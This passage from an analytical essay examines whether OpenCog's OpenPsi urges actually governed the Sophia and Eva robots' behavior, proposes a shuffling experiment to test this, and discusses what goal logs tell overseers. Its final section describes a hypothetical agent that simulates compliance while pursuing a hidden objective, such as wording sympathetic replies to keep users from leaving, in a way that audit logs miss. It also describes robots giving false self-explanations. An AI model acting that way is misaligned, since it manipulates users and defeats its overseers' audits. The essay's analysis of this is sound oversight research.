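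The share premise fails most clearly in Sophia's best-known appearances. David Hanson told the television host Jimmy Fallon that Sophia was "basically alive", and the robot joked that it should take over the show. According to Quartz's *How smart is the first robot citizen*, people supplied Sophia's lines for that conversation and its United Nations appearance, although Sophia may have determined when to say them. In its research setup, Sophia had no witty lines and answered questions such as whether a door was open or shut. Audiences were therefore most likely to see signs of a mind when Sophia depended most on prepared text.

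OpenPsi's rule selector may have picked Sophia's lines at some public events. Osiris' *Plan*, an undated page, says that the developers had connected Ghost, which stores its entries as OpenPsi rules, to Sophia's main control software and were using the combination at some of these events and in research trials. But it also says that they were still researching how to add goal-directed structures to the rules. If the rules used on stage had no distinct goals, the selector was mostly matching contexts, as an ordinary chatbot does.

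Among the robots, the 2018 meditation sessions are the strongest case for OpenPsi governing behavior. OpenPsi adjusted the dialogue to how willing each participant was, which satisfies the input premise and makes the difference premise likely. The share premise is only partly true, because people had written the exercises and Sophia's face mostly mirrored the participant's.

| System | Input | Difference | Share | Likely degree |
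|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual robot in the block world | probably | likely, untested | probably | choosing among prepared actions |
| Eva obeying a spoken command | no | no | no | none |
| Eva with nobody giving orders | probably | unknown | unknown | unclear |
| Sophia reciting prepared lines | no sign of it | no sign of it | no | none, or timing at most |
| Sophia guiding meditation in 2018 | yes | likely, untested | partly | choosing among prepared actions |

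### The missing experiment

The two abstracts on game characters and the reports on the robots don't describe any experiment that tests the difference premise. Such an experiment would alter only the urges and compare the agent's behavior with and without the change.

An experimenter could *freeze* each urge at its average value or *shuffle* its values over time, so that the agent has the same values but at the wrong moments. Shuffling is usually better. Suppose the dog's urge for energy is 0.9 half the time, when it is hungry, and 0.1 the other half, when it is full. Its urge for company stays at 0.4. Eating has a strength of 0.9 and approaching the owner 0.8. To keep the example simple, the experimenter sets the dog's hunger, so eating doesn't change it.

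| Version of the dog | Eats when hungry | Eats when full | Eats overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal urges | 72% | 22% | 47% |
| Energy urge frozen at 0.5 | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Energy urge shuffled | 47% | 47% | 47% |

Freezing the urge removes the link between hunger and eating, but it also makes the dog eat more overall. If the frozen dog did worse at some other task, the experimenter wouldn't know whether the missing link or the extra meals caused it. The shuffled dog eats exactly as often as the normal one and differs only in when it eats.

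In a real game, eating relieves hunger, so the two dogs would soon be in different situations and hard to compare. The experimenter can avoid this by saving the program's state at, say, a thousand decisions, then replacing the urges in each saved state with those from another moment and recalculating the chance of each action. In the example, the chance of eating changes by about 50 percentage points if the dog was hungry at one moment and full at the other, and doesn't change otherwise, so the average change is about 25 points. Comparing chances prevents the experimenter from mistaking a random draw for an effect of the urges.

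The result would indicate how much OpenPsi influences decisions. If OpenPsi only displays a state, the dog's expression changes but the chances of each action don't. If it breaks ties, the chances change only when two options are nearly equal. If it chooses among prepared actions, they change often. Replaying decisions can't detect original plans, because it only recalculates the chances of actions already on the list. To detect original plans, the experimenter would have to let the agent run, look for plans that nobody had supplied, and check whether they disappeared when the urges no longer matched the situation.

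A similar experiment would work for Sophia. In half the sessions, the robot would use the urges recorded from an earlier participant's session, so a hesitant person might get the sequence that suited an eager one. Participants wouldn't know which version they had. If they noticed no difference and felt just as relaxed, OpenPsi might have changed the conversation without improving it. Whether it improved the conversation is a separate question from whether it governed Sophia's behavior, and arguably the more important one for a meditation guide.

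### One program or two?

The developers disagreed about whether OpenPsi could be tested as a single system. In March 2018, in the thread that CICS-Oleg opened, Vepstas described it as two subsystems tangled together. One is a rule selector, for finding "what steps or rules carry me towards" accomplishing a task. The other is a psychological model, which he thought very naive, for deciding what goals to have based on feelings such as happiness. He wrote that he and others had tried to separate the two but had not finished.

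Belayneh, the maintainer, replied the next day that he didn't know what there was to untangle, because the code already had separate modules called "openpsi" and "openpsi dynamics". He suggested renaming the selector after goal-oriented action planning and changing "demand" to "goal" in it.

Eight months later, Vepstas proposed testing whether the selector could work without the dynamics code. If it could, the developers should move that code elsewhere, and if not, the two were not yet separate. This is a better criterion than Belayneh's, because a module can constantly depend on another that sits in a different folder. A developer could easily check this by deleting the dynamics folder and seeing whether the selector still builds and picks rules, but nobody in the thread reported trying it.

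The dispute continued in June 2019, when a developer in ferrouswheel's thread on side effects called OpenPsi a mashup of an optimization mechanism and a "not very good" theory of psychology. In the developer's view, the cleanup included separating the two and writing a note on how to use them together or separately. OpenCog's README still lists separating them as an open task.

Vepstas's complaints deserve some weight because he had worked on the code, but they are not decisive. Two days after that thread began, he wrote in ferrouswheel's other thread that he had "never had a very clear idea" of how OpenPsi worked. The documentation doesn't resolve the question either. In 2018 Vepstas had called one description of OpenPsi "inaccurate in 120 different ways" and recognized it as something he had written long before.

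If Belayneh was right and the selector could run alone, it would still need a number for each urge, but that number could come from anywhere. A programmer could fix it at 0.5, or a script could lower it when a participant declined an exercise. Saying "OpenPsi picked this action" would then no longer imply that a demand had moved away from its target, or that arousal or any other modulator had played a part. Evidence that Ghost produced OpenPsi rules would concern the selector and would not support Psi theory.

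The psychological model could also produce a curve of rising fear while a script chose every action. OpenPsi therefore governed a robot only if the selector made the choice and the psychological model supplied the values that mattered. The 2018 meditation sessions are evidence that the selector made the choices. They are much weaker evidence for the model's role, because the urges changed in response to what people said about the exercises, much like priorities in a script.

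Experimenters could also compare the full system with a selector that runs alone. Developers who found the psychology naive could replace it without rewriting the rules. But even Vepstas's test would show only whether the selector's code depends on the dynamics code. A selector might fail to build without the dynamics code and still make the same choices whatever values that code produced.

### What became of the software

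Anyone who wanted to run the missing experiment on the original OpenPsi would first have to repair it. OpenCog's README marks the repository as "Obsolete! As of 2021" and warns that some tests fail, others won't run, and some code won't compile. The developers had moved the parts they considered most interesting and best maintained into separate repositories, but left OpenPsi in the old one with Ghost and the chatbots. The README says someone might revive the old code.

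OpenCog's project page also lists its robot work, "Hanson Robotics Eva/Sophia", among its "fossils", along with Ghost, the attention system and PLN. The list doesn't name OpenPsi, but it includes any repository marked obsolete. OpenCog describes these projects as experiments that were educational and supported some of its design ideas, but "turned out to be unworkable". This means developers no longer maintain several of the parts that OpenPsi's design relied on. But the judgment covers a whole collection of programs, so it doesn't show that urges were a bad way to choose actions.

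OpenPsi's successors exist mostly as code and designs, without behavioral results. Zewdu reports a working port of demand modeling to Hyperon and mentions checking it with logic datasets and stored internal states. Such checks can show that the port calculates a demand correctly, but not that an agent acts on it. The forum notice *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)* directs readers to MetaMo's code and user documentation. It promotes the framework as the solution to a "core market gap" in keeping AI systems stable, adaptable and ethical, but gives no results.

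Mikeda and Goertzel are more cautious about their 2026 design for conversational agents, which they say is not "a complete implemented system". They recommend building it in stages, starting with the stored state and the basic loop that handles each turn of a conversation. Given OpenPsi's history, they sensibly want to avoid "a grand unified motivational system that never becomes operational".

The next planned stage would make the missing experiment much easier. The modules that estimate needs and set modulators would be swappable, so a developer could replace the needs estimator with one that returned shuffled values and compare the results. The developer could do this as soon as the agent could select actions, well before the rest of the design was finished.

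### What a list of goals tells an overseer

How well an overseer can predict a robot's behavior from its goals depends on what share of its actions OpenPsi's rule selector chooses. Suppose the robot performs 100 actions in an afternoon, of which the rule selector chooses 20 and scripts and commands produce the other 80. Even an accurate list of goals explains only the 20. If the overseer sees a worrying goal and sets its urge to zero, the other 80 actions continue as before.

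The list could also produce convincing but false explanations. Near its end, *World Models* suggests letting people ask Eva, "Why did you smile?" Eva would answer by explaining OpenPsi's recent decisions. But suppose Bob has just told Eva to look happy, while OpenPsi's records contain a fairly strong goal of greeting Alice. Eva might answer that it smiled to greet Alice, when it actually smiled because of Bob's command.

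The draft also warns that if programmers keep some of the robot's state in ordinary program objects outside the Atomspace, that state is effectively invisible to the subsystems that need it. An overseer who reads only the Atomspace can't see it either. OpenPsi's private index of contexts and actions had the same fault.

An overseer therefore needs a record of which program issued each action, as well as a list of goals. The 2026 design partly meets this need. The agent first selects an abstract action, such as empathizing, and then words it, so the log contains both the decision and the text. Staying silent is one of these actions. When a fault silenced Sophia for eight minutes in the 2017 pilot, an engineer first suspected the connection to the robot and refreshed a browser page. A log like the 2026 design's would include an entry for a deliberate silence, so a missing entry would suggest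 a fault.

Mikeda and Goertzel worry about a harder case, a system that simulates compliance while it pursues a hidden objective. To address this, they keep the agent's states, actions and confidence open to audit, along with the governor's limits. They also require the motivational state to consist of lasting variables that "causally constrain action selection", so a description the system writes of its own motives would not be enough.

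This is a reasonable reply, but auditing a log can't meet the causal requirement. The log can show that nurturing was high before the agent chose to empathize, but the shuffling experiment would test whether nurturing caused that choice. Even if the effect were large, a hidden objective would still be possible, because the visible needs could influence many choices without determining all of them.

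The wording of replies is one place where such an objective could operate. Suppose CompanionAgent selects "empathize", and a language model has learned to write sympathetic replies that also discourage people from ending the conversation. The log would still record an appropriate need and action. The governor wouldn't prevent this, because it limits changes only in the state that the designers chose to represent. An auditor could collect several hundred replies written for "empathize" in different conversations and check how often they give the user a reason to stay.
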